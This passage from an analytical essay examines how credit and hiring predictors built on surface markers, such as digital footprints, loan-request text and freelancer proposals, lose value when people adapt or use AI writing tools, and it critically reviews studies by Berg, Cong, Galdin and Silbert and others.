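| Lower-case typing | use capitals, or let the browser fill in the form | 1.15 |
| Error in the email address | check it, or let the browser fill it in | 1.78 |
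| Do-not-track setting | change a setting once | 0.14 |
| Name or number in the address | open a new free account | 0.30 and 0.19 |
| Which free email provider | open an account elsewhere | 1.79 |
| Route to the shop | type in the shop's web address | 0.70 |
| Time of purchase | fill the basket at night and order the next day | 0.63 |
| Paid or free email provider | pay for an account | 0.98 |
| Device and operating system | buy or borrow another device | 1.71 |

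A browser that fills in the form removes both typing markers, even if the customer is as careless as before and has never heard of credit scoring. Berg and colleagues give this too little weight when they describe typing mistakes as an intrinsic habit that is hard to change. Customers may also find it easier to switch devices than the price of a new one suggests, since the largest contrast is between phones and desktops and many people own both.

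If every customer adopted the safest-looking value of each marker that is free to change, only the variables that cost money to change would still distinguish customers, and the AUC would fall from 69.6% to about 61%.

The argument that people will adapt is fullest in the working-paper version, *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018). It starts from the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas: a pattern in past behaviour may disappear once someone bases a policy on it, because people respond to the policy. What happens next depends on the cost of imitation. Let b be the value to a customer of paying by invoice, and let c(good) and c(bad) be the costs of showing the favourable marker for reliable and unreliable customers. The marker continues to separate the two groups if

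c(good) < b < c(bad)

If the benefit of adopting a marker outweighs the money or effort it takes for both reliable and unreliable customers, everyone adopts it and it becomes uninformative. If only reliable customers find it worthwhile, it can become more informative than before. Typing capital letters takes almost no effort for either group, so capitalization should lose its value as a marker once the rule is known. A high price alone does not keep a marker informative. An iPhone costs everyone the same, so it separates the groups only if unreliable customers find the money harder to raise.

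Customers seem to value the invoice. About 85% of those offered one completed their purchase, compared with 45% of the others, though the two groups also differ in other ways. Some of the rules are public. The British car insurer Admiral admitted in 2018 that it charged Hotmail users more, and a driver who reads that can open another email account in minutes.

Berg and colleagues worry about the customers as much as the forecast. They compare managing a digital footprint to wearing an expensive suit to the bank, as people once did, except that the suit can come off after the meeting. To improve their footprint, people have to watch everyday habits that have nothing to do with money, instead of handling money prudently as they would to improve a credit score.

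They argue this part without measuring how people respond. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes an experiment designed to measure that response. Researchers gave 1,557 people in Kenya an app that imitates digital lending apps and decides on cash payments based on how each person uses the phone. They estimated how hard each behaviour is to manipulate and built decision rules that account for this. The best measurements for applicants who change their text come from the loan requests that ChatGPT rewrote.

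### Predicting the trait from the other inputs

A lender that knows a trait for a sample of customers can test whether its other inputs contain information about that trait. It trains a second model to predict the trait from those inputs and measures the AUC on new customers. An AUC near 50% means that the second model could not predict the trait, although a better model might. A high AUC means that the original model could use the trait without receiving it as an input.

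Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, calculated this AUC for several standard datasets. The other inputs predicted gender with an AUC of 93% in a dataset on personal incomes. The AUC was 79% for predicting whether an applicant was over 25 in a German credit dataset, and 68% for predicting ethnicity in a dataset on employment. Ceccon and colleagues treat values above 90% as very strong and values below 70% as weak.

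To test when such leakage does harm, they also relabelled every high-earning woman in the income training data as a low earner, then tested the resulting model on correct labels. Before the relabelling, the share of high earners whom the model recognised was 8 percentage points lower for women than for men. Afterwards, it was 55 points lower. The same change to the employment data, which has weaker proxies, raised the gap between ethnic groups only from 5 to 9 points. Leakage is therefore most dangerous when the training labels are already wrong for one group.

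A second check is to add the trait to the original model. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) gives the example of a bank that predicts default from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts. Once the bank adds marital status, both variables lose all their predictive power, so they were only proxies for divorce. Real cases are rarely this clear, because a proxy keeps some of its weight if the trait is measured with error or if the proxy also carries other information.

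Berg and colleagues in effect ran this second check for age and gender, and the footprint passed. They could not run it for conscientiousness because nobody had recorded it. A shop could do so by giving a sample of its customers a questionnaire on the trait. If the footprint predicts the answers, the markers are linked to conscientiousness. If the email-error variable loses its weight in the default model once the answers are included, it was mainly a proxy for conscientiousness.

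### Gender in Taiwanese credit card data

Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, applied the first check to 30,000 records of Taiwanese credit card customers. The records contain financial inputs (credit limit and monthly bills, payments and repayment status) and personal details (gender, age, education and marital status). They tested twelve configurations, combining two types of model, three ways of compensating for the small number of defaults, and two sets of inputs, with and without the personal details. In each, they trained one model to predict default and another to predict gender.

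The default models passed the usual fairness tests. In particular, they gave men and women favourable predictions at nearly the same rate. The models that predicted gender reached an AUC of up to 65%.

Navya and colleagues conclude that finances reveal gender, and write that models can reconstruct it with "high fidelity". That wording is too strong, because the best of their twelve results is an AUC of 65%, which is weak on the scale of Ceccon and colleagues. The configurations with age and marital status also did better than those with only financial inputs, for which the paper gives no separate AUC. Finances plausibly leak some information about gender, but how much is unknown.

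To identify the variables responsible, the paper relies on SHAP values. The credit limit and the latest bill had normalised values of up to 0.20 and 0.22 in the models that predicted gender, and both also mattered for predicting default. There are several reasons not to read this as proof that the default model discriminates:

- Normalised SHAP values compare the inputs of one model with each other. Even a model that predicts gender barely better than chance has a most important input.
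- The values are unstable. The credit limit ranged from 0.03 to 0.20 across configurations, perhaps partly because successive monthly bills are so similar that a model can use one in place of another.
- An input can predict both gender and default for separate reasons. A bank may set a low limit because a customer has missed payments, and that would predict default among men and women alike.

The paper also reports that the SHAP values for age differ strongly between men and women, and infers that the model assesses them by different signals. That doesn't follow. In a logistic regression with independent inputs, the SHAP value of age is

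weight × (customer's age − average age)

The weight is the same for everyone, so the values differ between men and women whenever their ages differ. A more direct test would be to change only the recorded gender, if the model receives it, or to try to predict gender from the default score. If the score contains almost no information about gender, the model has made little use of what its inputs reveal about gender.

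All of these checks require knowing the true trait for at least some customers. Lenders who lack it often substitute a prediction, and *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that this can fail. Suppose a lender guesses gender from four districts of equal size, in which 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% of customers are women. It guesses "woman" in the first two and "man" in the others. If it approves everyone in the first and third districts and nobody elsewhere, it approves half of the supposed women and half of the supposed men, but 65% of the actual women and 35% of the actual men.

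## Loan requests rewritten by ChatGPT

Netzer and colleagues doubted that borrowers could learn to write like people who repay, but a borrower with ChatGPT doesn't have to learn how. To find out how this would affect a lender, Cong and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite old Prosper loan requests. Their data cover 231,144 requests from the same months of 2007 and 2008 that Netzer and colleagues studied.

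This design changes only the text of the loan requests. The borrowers, their finances and their repayment records stay the same, so the link between borrowers' traits and repayment can't have changed. If a model predicts default less well from the new texts, the rewriting is responsible. A comparison of loans from before and after ChatGPT's release could not separate this link as cleanly from the link between traits and text.

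### The prompt and the new texts

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They prompted it to act as someone with years of lending experience and rewrite the narrative in a loan application. The prompt's rules were to improve the clarity and readability, emphasise anything that helps lenders decide, make the reason compelling, and make the borrower "sound trustworthy". To avoid depending on one phrasing, they generated ten versions of each rule and drew one at random for each request.

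| Feature | Original: average (standard deviation) | Rewritten: average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 196 (128) | 231 (81) |
| Spelling and grammar errors per 100 words | 11.0 (5.2) | 3.9 (2.5) |
| Words with six or more letters | 23.9% (5.8) | 34.2% (3.7) |
| SMOG reading level in years of schooling | 10.6 (4.0) | 15.7 (2.1) |
| Positive tone | 0.73 (0.16) | 0.74 (0.15) |

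A higher SMOG score means a text is harder to read, but Cong and colleagues describe the rewritten requests' higher scores as better readability. The prompt had asked for clarity, yet the average request went from a level suited to a high-school student to one suited to someone about to finish college.

The error counts are probably too high. Netzer and colleagues found only 2.4 misspellings in an average request, so 11 errors per 100 words before rewriting seems high, even with grammar errors included. ChatGPT rarely misspells words, so many of the 3.9 errors per 100 words left after rewriting are probably false alarms, such as names the checking software doesn't recognize. The true fall in errors may be larger than the 65% in the data.

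Most of these changes appear even when the prompt doesn't ask for a persuasive text. When the researchers left out all the rules and just asked for a rewrite, errors still fell by 47% and the SMOG score rose to 14.0. But the texts became 6% shorter instead of 18% longer.

Raters preferred the rewritten requests. One group rated the writing quality of 120 requests and their rewrites on a scale from 1 to 10, and another group rated how willing they would be to lend. None of the raters knew which texts came from ChatGPT. Average writing quality rose from 5.3 to 7.6, and willingness to lend from 4.5 to 6.0. According to slides that Cong and colleagues presented in May 2026, there were only ten raters, and each text got one rating for quality and one for willingness. The direction of the effect is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

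None of the measured features predicted default well to begin with. Defaulters made 9.8 errors per 100 words and repayers made 9.3, and the error count alone had an AUC of about 53%. Defaulters also wrote longer requests, averaging 235 words against 215. On Lending Club, however, defaulters wrote slightly shorter descriptions. A model that learned how length relates to default on one platform would therefore adjust its predictions in the wrong direction on the other.

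### A lender model that allows for refused loans

Cong and colleagues built a model to stand in for a lender. BERT turns the text of the loan request into a list of numbers, a second network does the same for the financial data, and a final layer combines the two lists into a probability of repayment.

The model faces the selective labels problem, since lenders had funded only 8.4% of the requests. The researchers address it with a method that the economist James Heckman published in 1979. In its classic form, it works like this:

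1. Train a selection model on all requests to predict which ones lenders funded.
2. For each funded loan, use that prediction to estimate how much the lenders must have liked about the borrower that the data do not record.
3. Train the repayment model on the funded loans, with this estimate as an additional input.
4. Predict repayment for any request, funded or not, with the effect of the additional input removed.

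The estimate in the second step is called the inverse Mills ratio:

λ = φ(z) / Φ(z)

Here Φ(z) is the predicted chance of funding, and φ(z) is the height of the normal bell curve at z. If a request had a 90% chance of funding, λ is 0.2. If lenders funded a request that had only a 5% chance, λ is 2.1, which means the unrecorded factors were on average 2.1 standard deviations in its favour. On Prosper, such a factor could be a reassuring answer to a lender's question. If these factors also make repayment more likely, the poor-looking requests that were funded will have been repaid more often than similar requests would be in general, so the correction lowers the repayment forecast for such requests.

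Cong and colleagues adapt this to neural networks by building the same assumption into the loss function. They train the selection network first. Then they train the repayment network while estimating the correlation between the unrecorded factors that affect funding and those that affect repayment.

The correction relies on the assumption that the unrecorded factors follow a bell curve. Researchers usually support such a correction with a variable that affects funding but not repayment, such as how much money lenders had that week. Cong and colleagues describe the same features as inputs to both networks, so their correction depends heavily on the bell-curve assumption, which nobody can check.

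### Three scenarios

The researchers trained the model on 80% of the requests and tested it on the rest, once with the original texts, once with rewritten texts in the test set only, and once with rewritten texts in both sets.

| Text used for training | Text used for testing | AUC | Annual return | Bad loans judged good | Good loans judged bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 74.1% | 14.4% | – | – |
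| original | original | 75.0% | 23.9% | 6.78% | 21.68% |
| original | rewritten | 74.2% | 14.5% | 15.09% | 18.94% |
| rewritten | rewritten | 75.0% | 20.6% | 12.19% | 19.87% |

Including the text of loan requests raised the AUC by 0.9 points in the original data. When ChatGPT rewrote the test requests and the model was not retrained, the gain shrank to 0.1 points, which is not statistically significant. Retraining on rewritten requests brought the AUC back to 75.0%. Cong and colleagues call the case without retraining "small-scale adoption", which refers to lenders' beliefs about adoption, since ChatGPT rewrote every request in the test.

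The 0.9-point difference may overstate what the text added, because it compares two kinds of model. The 74.1% comes from an ensemble made mostly of decision trees, and the 75.0% comes from a neural network. Adding text features to the ensemble raised its AUC by only 0.4 points. The neural network may predict better than the ensemble whatever its inputs. The fall from 75.0% to 74.2% doesn't have this problem, since both figures come from the same network.

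Text appears to improve returns far more than it improves AUC. The researchers calculated returns for the 1,000 loans with the highest expected profit, as Netzer and colleagues had done, and text supposedly added 9.5 percentage points a year. In the earlier study, a larger gain in AUC raised returns by only about two points a year, and the ensemble that Cong and colleagues tested also gained only 1.9 points from text.

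One reason for caution about the drop from 23.9% to 14.5% is that the calculation includes requests that lenders had refused. Their outcomes are unknown, so the researchers filled them in with predictions from another version of their own model. Since lenders refused more than nine requests in ten, predicted outcomes could make up much of the portfolio. That other model probably learned from the original texts, and if so, its predictions will tend to agree with those of a lender model that also reads the original texts. Some of the drop could then come from differences between two models' predictions for people who never got a loan.

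### How many bad loans the model approved

The reported false positive rate more than doubled, from 6.78% to 15.09%. This rate is normally the number of bad loans a model approves divided by the number of all bad loans. Cong and colleagues instead divide by "the number of positive cases". Approval is the positive outcome in their setup, so the denominator could be all good loans or all approved ones, and the meaning of the increase depends on which they used.

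None of these definitions fits the AUC. Under the usual one, the model approves 6.78% of the bad loans and rejects 21.68% of the good ones, so its AUC should be at least 86%, not 75%. With the 35% default rate among funded loans, the other two definitions imply an even higher AUC. The error rates probably refer to a different set of loans, perhaps one that again includes refused requests with predicted outcomes. The direction of the change is informative, but the levels are hard to interpret.

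With rewritten texts, the old model approved more bad loans but also rejected fewer good ones (last column of the table), so it was more lenient. That is to be expected if every request looks better, as in the invented typo example. A lender who notices that scores have generally risen can raise the cut-off for approval. This would undo the leniency but not the loss of AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off.

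### Convergence and lost information

Cong and colleagues suggest that text lost its value because the requests became more alike. They measured this with cosine similarity. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning, and the similarity of two texts x and y is

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. In an example from the slides, "The new movie is awesome" scores 0.89 with "The new movie is so great" and 0.05 with "The dog plays in the garden".

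Before ChatGPT rewrote them, loan requests varied most among borrowers with the best credit grades and least among those with the worst. Rewriting made requests more similar on average within every grade. The increase was largest for the best grades, so the level of similarity differed less between grades.

The same happens outside simulations. Sourati and colleagues studied Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts, and found that writing complexity varied less in all three after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For the stories and abstracts, months with more AI-written text tended to precede months with less variance. They found no such relationship for the news articles.

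Borrowers' texts can converge without losing the information that distinguishes them. Suppose one borrower makes 12 errors per 100 words and another makes 4, and a writing tool reduces these to 3 and 1. The texts are more alike, but the first borrower still makes three times as many errors. A model trained on the old texts would classify both borrowers as unusually careful writers, but one trained on the new texts could learn that three errors now indicate what twelve used to. Information is permanently lost only if the tool removes a difference completely or adds so much random variation that it obscures the remaining difference.

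Some markers of personality survive rewriting. Sourati and colleagues compared word use with questionnaire scores and found that the correlation between neuroticism and negative emotion words was 0.19 in the original texts and 0.20 in the rewritten ones. Conscientiousness was still linked to swear words after rewriting, but its link to negative emotion words was no longer statistically significant.

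They also trained classifiers to predict personality from the original texts and applied them to the rewritten ones. The average F1 score fell from 0.658 to 0.602. Guessing would score 0.514, so the classifiers lost about two fifths of their advantage over guessing. This matches the scenario with the old lender model, and retraining might have recovered part of the loss here too. The errors were not random; for example, the classifiers mistook many writers for less extraverted than they were. A retrained classifier could correct for a shift that affects everybody.

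### What the retrained model relies on

Cong and colleagues argue that the retrained lender model got back to 75.0% by relying more on hard information, such as credit grades and past delinquencies, rather than by recovering the lost information. They cite SHAP values, in which the financial data's share rose from 84% for the old model with rewritten texts to 88% after retraining.

This reading conflicts with their own measure of soft information:

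soft information = performance with text and financial data − performance with financial data alone

By this formula, the retrained model gains 75.0 − 74.1 = 0.9 points from text, as much as the original model did. Text's share of SHAP values is a poor substitute for this figure. Text had a 16% share in the original model when it added 0.1 points, and a 12% share in the retrained model when it added 0.9. A large share can mean that a model relies on misleading text. The percentages are also uncertain, because the researchers calculated them on a simpler model that imitates the lender model, and their chart shows no share for text above 13%.

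Cong and colleagues could still be right if the neural network reaches 75.0% from the financial data alone, because the retrained version could then have learned to ignore the text. They don't report how the network does without text, so this remains possible. But in that case the original requests added nothing either, and ChatGPT had no soft information to destroy. The drop to 74.2% would show only that a model does worse when it applies rules learned from the original requests to the rewritten ones.

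Cong and colleagues write in their slides that lenders who adjust "recapture some soft information". The finance researcher Byoung-Hyoun Hwang agrees, writing "Text useful again after retraining" in *Discussion of "Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age"* (2026). This is the more natural interpretation of the published figures, though the return stayed 3.3 points below its original level.

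Retraining helped only when the model learned from repayment. Cong and colleagues also trained a version to predict which requests lenders had funded, to represent lenders who keep deciding as they always have. Its annual return was 6.2% with the original texts and 5.2% when ChatGPT rewrote the test requests. After retraining on rewritten texts, the return fell further, to 2.1%, because training on past approvals doesn't reward a model for finding what still predicts default. The researchers write that adjustment more or less restores the earlier efficiency for such lenders, which doesn't match these numbers.

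### Retraining before the first default

A lender that wants to retrain on real requests written with ChatGPT has to wait to see whether the loans are repaid, and the Prosper loans ran for up to three years. The study suggests that a lender can instead rewrite its old requests with ChatGPT, keep the old repayment records and retrain immediately.

Retraining on simulated requests works only if they resemble the ones borrowers will actually send. In the simulation, ChatGPT always started from a text that the borrower had written in full, so traces of the original could survive. Hwang points out that a borrower can also give ChatGPT a few facts and ask it to choose the most persuasive story for a particular lender. Such a request may contain much less of the borrower's own writing, and a model retrained on polished originals would again be applied to texts unlike those it was trained on.

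Adoption will also be uneven at first, and in the typo example the effect on the ranking depended on who used the tool. Cong and colleagues simulated adoption rates from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, with the borrowers with the best credit adopting first, and retrained the lender model each time. At practically every rate, rewriting a request improved the borrower's predicted chance of funding. Since the tool costs almost nothing, they conclude that everyone will end up using it. But once everyone does and lenders have adjusted, most requests have a slightly lower predicted chance of funding than before ChatGPT.

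This conclusion assumes that lenders respond to text as the model does. Hwang doubts that the model represents the human lenders on Prosper well. Readers tend to rate AI-written text highly when they don't know its origin, and to trust it less once they suspect that AI wrote it. If lenders marked down requests that sounded like ChatGPT, some borrowers would do better to keep their own wording.

### Changes of meaning

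The experiment is hard to interpret mainly because ChatGPT changed what the requests said as well as how they said it. One borrower had promised never to miss a payment and listed a monthly income of $3,700. The rewrite kept both points but added that the income allows for "ample liquidity" and that the borrower's "financial prudence is unquestionably apparent". Another borrower wanted to lend the money to others through Prosper and was waiting to see the results of "my lending efforts". ChatGPT changed this to "my borrowing ventures", which is close to the opposite.

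The AUC could have fallen because ChatGPT removed signs of carelessness, added the same reassuring claims to every request, or blurred facts about the loan. Only the first would mean that the markers of carefulness no longer showed how careful the borrower was. The second is likely, because the prompt asks for a compelling and trustworthy text. Cosine similarity can't distinguish these explanations, because an embedding reflects content at least as much as style. Cong and colleagues did not test a version in which ChatGPT corrected only the spelling and grammar.

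Even such a version might have changed more than style. Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021 and then revised after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same feedback to three language models, with instructions that ranged from expanding the essay to correcting only its grammar. They compared the essays' embeddings before and after revision. The students' revisions shifted the embeddings a little, in many different directions. The models' revisions shifted them further and mostly in the same direction. The shifts were still considerable when the models were told to make minimal edits or correct only the grammar.

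One student argued that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, was supposed to correct the grammar. In its version, the disadvantages do not outweigh the advantages, but America should still wait until it can introduce the cars efficiently.

The models also changed the words that Netzer and colleagues thought borrowers could hardly control. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronoun use by 31 to 56%, so a writing tool can remove habits that a borrower hasn't noticed.

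Sourati and colleagues' results are more reassuring about whether rewriting preserves meaning. They compared the embeddings of original and rewritten texts and found a similarity above 0.95 in 87% of cases. Both findings can be true, because a similarity score mostly captures what a text is about, and an essay that reverses its conclusion is still about self-driving cars. In a loan request, a small change such as dropping the word "overdue" could matter a great deal for the forecast while barely affecting the similarity score. But there is probably less room to change the meaning of a list of monthly expenses than of an opinion essay. It is therefore unclear how much content the Prosper requests lost.

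### When the lender does the rewriting

In another study, default became easier to predict after ChatGPT reworked the text. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used 2,460 loans that a Chinese bank made to small businesses in 2008 and 2009. The bank's loan officers had visited the businesses and written assessments of them. The researchers asked ChatGPT to list the factors in each assessment that supported repayment and those that could lead to default. They then trained one set of models on the officers' texts and another on ChatGPT's lists.

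The AUC was 61.6% with financial data alone. Adding the officers' assessments to a model based on BERT raised it to 66.7%, and adding ChatGPT's lists instead raised it to 71.0%. Most of the improvement came from the reasons to expect default, which alone gave an AUC of 70.6%. The reasons to expect repayment alone gave 66.2%, slightly less than the officers' assessments.

These figures are uncertain because only 60 of the borrowers defaulted, and about 18 of them were in the test set. With so few defaults, an AUC near 70% has a standard error of about seven points, more than the difference between the two kinds of text. Results also varied with the system that did the rewriting. GPT-4's texts did at least as well as those from the first version of ChatGPT in the BERT model, but texts from two Chinese systems, ChatGLM2 and Baichuan2, did worse than the officers' own.

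ChatGPT's lists were also less useful for finding the riskiest borrowers. Wu and colleagues measured this with the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high if most of the borrowers that a model ranks as riskiest do default. The area fell from 0.203 with the officers' texts to 0.099 with the lists. They suspect that ChatGPT softened the officers' warnings. The weaker ranking matters because a bank will want to refuse only a few borrowers when 2.4% of them default. At the most profitable cut-off, it would have refused fewer than 20 of the 738 borrowers in the test set, and in that range the officers' texts worked better. The extra profit from ChatGPT's lists was highest when the bank refused about half the borrowers, which no bank with so few defaults would do.

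| | Prosper, old model | Prosper, retrained model | Chinese bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the original | borrower | borrower | loan officer |
| Whom the rewrite serves | borrower | borrower | lender |
| What ChatGPT was asked for | a convincing request | a convincing request | reasons for and against repayment |
| Training text | original | rewritten | rewritten |
| Change in AUC | −0.8 points | none | +4.3 points |

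The old Prosper model and the bank's model differ in every row of the table, so their opposite results don't contradict each other. The middle column shows that retraining alone removed the loss on Prosper but didn't produce a gain. The gain at the bank, if real, more likely came from the different task. At the bank, ChatGPT had to look for signs of trouble in a text whose author had no reason to hide them, whereas on Prosper it had to make every borrower sound reliable.

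In the bank's data, officers wrote less about borrowers who later defaulted, averaging 164 words compared with 210 for other borrowers, but ChatGPT wrote more about them, averaging 406 words compared with 354. Without retraining, a model that had learned from the officers' texts to associate short texts with default would have treated ChatGPT's longest texts as a sign of lower risk.

In most of their tests, Wu and colleagues got better predictions from the original and rewritten requests together than from either alone, so each version probably contains information that the other lacks. A bank that commissions the rewriting has both versions, but a lender whose applicants use ChatGPT receives only the rewritten one.

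## Job applications on Freelancer.com before and after AI writing tools

On Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short remote jobs, workers began to write real applications with AI. Prosper's borrowers, by contrast, never used ChatGPT, and Cong and colleagues rewrote their requests years later. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how much the AI-written applications still revealed about the workers. Nobody deployed a trained model, so the predictors here are the employers, who decided whom to hire, and the regressions that Galdin and Silbert fitted to those decisions and to the results of the jobs.

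The case is still relevant to learned proxies because an employer choosing among strangers, like a credit model, has to infer a latent trait from surface markers. Here the trait is ability and the marker is the written application. If well-tailored applications went with good work in the past, an employer or a model can learn to favor them, and both will misjudge applicants once tailoring no longer depends on ability. The main difference is that employers can adjust when they hear about ChatGPT, while a trained model's weights stay the same until someone retrains it.

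### Proposals, clicks and a one-click writing tool

An employer on Freelancer.com posts a job, and workers reply with a price (the bid) and a short written proposal. The site ranks the replies mostly by the workers' reputation. The employer then hires one worker or nobody, and can rate the finished job from one to five stars. Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them.

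The site's click records show when a worker first opened a job post and when the worker applied. The study uses the time between the two as its measure of effort. This measure is crude, since a worker may leave the page open while doing something else, and it is usable for only about 70% of applications. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, applications took an average of 1.47 minutes, and half took less than 42 seconds.

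In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave members on certain paid plans a button that writes a proposal from the job post and the worker's profile. Employers can't see who used it, but the researchers can. Workers used the button for 14% of the applications sent after ChatGPT's release, and nobody knows how many of the others came from ChatGPT itself.

### Scoring how well a proposal fits the job

Galdin and Silbert had Llama 4 Maverick, a language model from Meta, read each proposal next to its job post and answer nine questions with 0, 1 or 2 points. Five questions concern tailoring: whether the worker has read the post, written for this job in particular, understood its goal, understood its difficulty, and offered a plan or a specific question. The other four concern relevant skills, relevant experience, clear English and a professional tone. The score is

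score = 18/28 × (2 × tailoring points + general points)

so it runs from 0 to 18. A proposal gets no tailoring points if less than 4% of it differs from another proposal by the same worker.

One employer wanted a Shopify store where customers could design their own blankets. A worker spent 33 seconds on a proposal that promised to build the site "exactly with the functionality that you need" and listed some programming languages. It scored 6. Another worker spent a little over two minutes on a proposal that scored 14.79, although its grammar was worse. It mentioned the blanket colours and photo uploads, and offered to recommend, after a discussion, either adapting the shop's theme or writing a private app.

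The researchers chose not to train a model on which proposals won jobs, because it would have learned what happened to win before ChatGPT, and they needed a measure that meant the same in both periods. Their measure carries a different risk, since a language model may rate text higher when another language model wrote it. They checked a small sample against human readers' judgements, and simpler measures based on word overlap gave similar results.

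### What a tailored proposal was worth

Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $25.67, when bids averaged about $149. The estimate controls for reputation, country and how soon the worker found the job. It covers only applications that the employer had probably looked at, judging by clicks, timing and position in the list.

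Most of this value came from tailoring. In separate regressions, an increase of one standard deviation on the five tailoring questions was worth $26.92, and the same increase on the four general questions was worth $6.58. The paper describes the second effect as indistinguishable from zero, but it is clearly positive given the reported standard error. One of the four general questions is about clear English, the closest counterpart here to spelling in a loan request, so clear English probably mattered only a little.

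Among hired workers, those whose tailoring score was three points higher were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to complete the job with five stars, after controlling for the same characteristics and the bid. The score was a useful but weak predictor, explaining 1.3% of the variation in this outcome on its own. If scores are normally distributed and between 30 and 70% of jobs ended with five stars, that corresponds to an AUC of about 57%, roughly as good as the BERT score on Lending Club.

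The label is also less objective than a loan default. Completing a job is a recorded event, but the star rating is the opinion of an employer whom the proposal may have impressed. Results also exist only for workers who were hired, which is the selective labels problem again. An employer who hired someone despite a generic proposal may have had another good reason to do so, so Galdin and Silbert think the true link between proposals and results was stronger than the measured one.

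Effort explains much of the link between the score and five-star completion. When the same worker spent twice as long on an application, the score rose by about 0.4 points on average. Time spent also predicted five-star completion, and including it in the regression reduced the score's effect by 41%. The remaining effect could be because a good proposal directly shows an understanding of the task, or just because time spent is a poor measure of effort.

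### After the writing tool

For the later period, Galdin and Silbert mainly use jobs posted from 26 March 2024 on, almost a year after the tool appeared.

| | Before ChatGPT | From March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, all proposals | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Average score, written with the site's tool | – | 11.88 |
| Change in score if the same worker spends twice as long, without the tool | +0.43 | +0.35 |
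| The same, with the tool | – | −0.24 |
| Value to employers of one standard deviation | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in the chance of five stars for three more points | +4.7 points | +0.8 points (not significant) |
| Change in the chance of five stars for twice the time | +3.5 points | +3.2 points |

The last two rows matter most for learned proxies. Workers who took more time still did better work, by nearly the same margin as before. But the score no longer reflected effort or predicted the result. The later sample has only 1,659 hired workers, yet even the upper end of the margin of error for the score's effect is less than half the old effect.

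With the tool, the link between time spent and score turned negative. A likely reason is that the first draft already mentions nearly everything in the job post, so editing tends to remove or replace some of those details. One AI-written proposal for a car finance website took 31 seconds and scored 14.79, the same as the careful blanket proposal. A worker who spent over two minutes on the same job without the tool scored 10.93.

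*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same tool with data from January to September 2023. It found that when a worker spent about three minutes longer editing an AI draft, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a difference equal to two thirds of the average chance. Workers may have edited more when a job suited them, so the editing itself may not have won the offers.

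The standard deviation of the proposals' scores rose from 2.96 to 4.63 because some workers used AI and others didn't. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but this helped them little in predicting who would do the job well.

A hiring model trained on the earlier choices and not retrained would have greatly overrated proposals from the tool. Employers had treated each extra point on the score like a bid about $9.20 lower. The average proposal from the tool scored 6.7 points above the old average, so the model would have ranked its sender as if the bid were about $62 lower.

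Employers adjusted only partly. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers still valued the score at $14.85 after it had stopped predicting results, so their conclusion that employers no longer demand the signal goes too far. Before ChatGPT, three more points raised the chance of being hired by 30 to 40%. The effect started to shrink soon after ChatGPT's release and fell to about 10% after the site introduced its AI writing tool.

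Cui and colleagues found a similar break with a simpler measure, the overlap in keywords between letter and job post. The link between this overlap and callbacks (private messages from the employer) fell by 52%, and the fall began in the first month. Few employers on the site hire repeatedly, so most can't have learned from disappointing results to give overlap less weight. They probably drew that conclusion from the news or from a sudden increase in polished letters.

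Employers gave more weight to workers' reputation on the site in place of their letters, and the link between reputation and callbacks grew by 22%. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the tool, and by 36% for letters written without it. Some of the letters written without the tool may have come from ChatGPT. But workers who wrote every word themselves probably also lost some of the benefit of tailoring, because employers could not reliably tell their letters from the rest.

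### Why effort made the marker informative

The economist Michael Spence described the underlying mechanism, costly signalling, in 1973, with education as his main example. It rests on the condition that Berg and colleagues applied to digital footprints, that a signal must cost people with the trait less than people without it. Galdin and Silbert's version for job proposals works like this:

1. Each worker knows his or her own ability, which employers can't see.
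2. Able workers find it easier to write a tailored proposal, perhaps because they can tell quickly what a job involves.
3. They therefore put more effort into their proposals.
4. More effort produces a higher score on average, with a lot of noise.
5. Employers notice that workers with tailored proposals do better work, and prefer them.
6. This preference is what makes the effort worthwhile in step 3.

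In symbols, a worker chooses the bid b and the effort t to maximise

P(b, t) × (b − c) − ½ × exp(−a) × t²

where P is the chance of being hired, c is what doing the job costs the worker, and a is ability. The worker pays for the effort whether or not the application succeeds. The best choice is to add effort until its marginal cost, exp(−a) × t, equals what a little more effort adds to the expected profit. If that gain is the same for two workers and one has half the cost factor exp(−a), that worker puts in twice the effort.

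Even two minutes of writing per application could distinguish applicants, because the time adds up over many applications. Before ChatGPT, each job drew about 29 applications, and in the fitted model employers hired someone for about 41% of jobs, so roughly one application in 70 succeeded. At a minute and a half per application, freelancers spent an average of about an hour and three quarters writing for each job they won.

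Step 2 no longer holds once workers have the writing tool. Able and less able workers can now each produce a highly tailored proposal with one click, so step 3 doesn't follow and the score stops distinguishing between them. The time a worker spends is still informative, as the five-star results show, but employers can't see it.

### A simulated market without signals

These comparisons do not show whether employers ended up with worse workers. To estimate that, Galdin and Silbert fitted their signalling model to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market without proposals. In the simulation, workers compete only on price, and employers otherwise see only each worker's reputation, country and arrival time.

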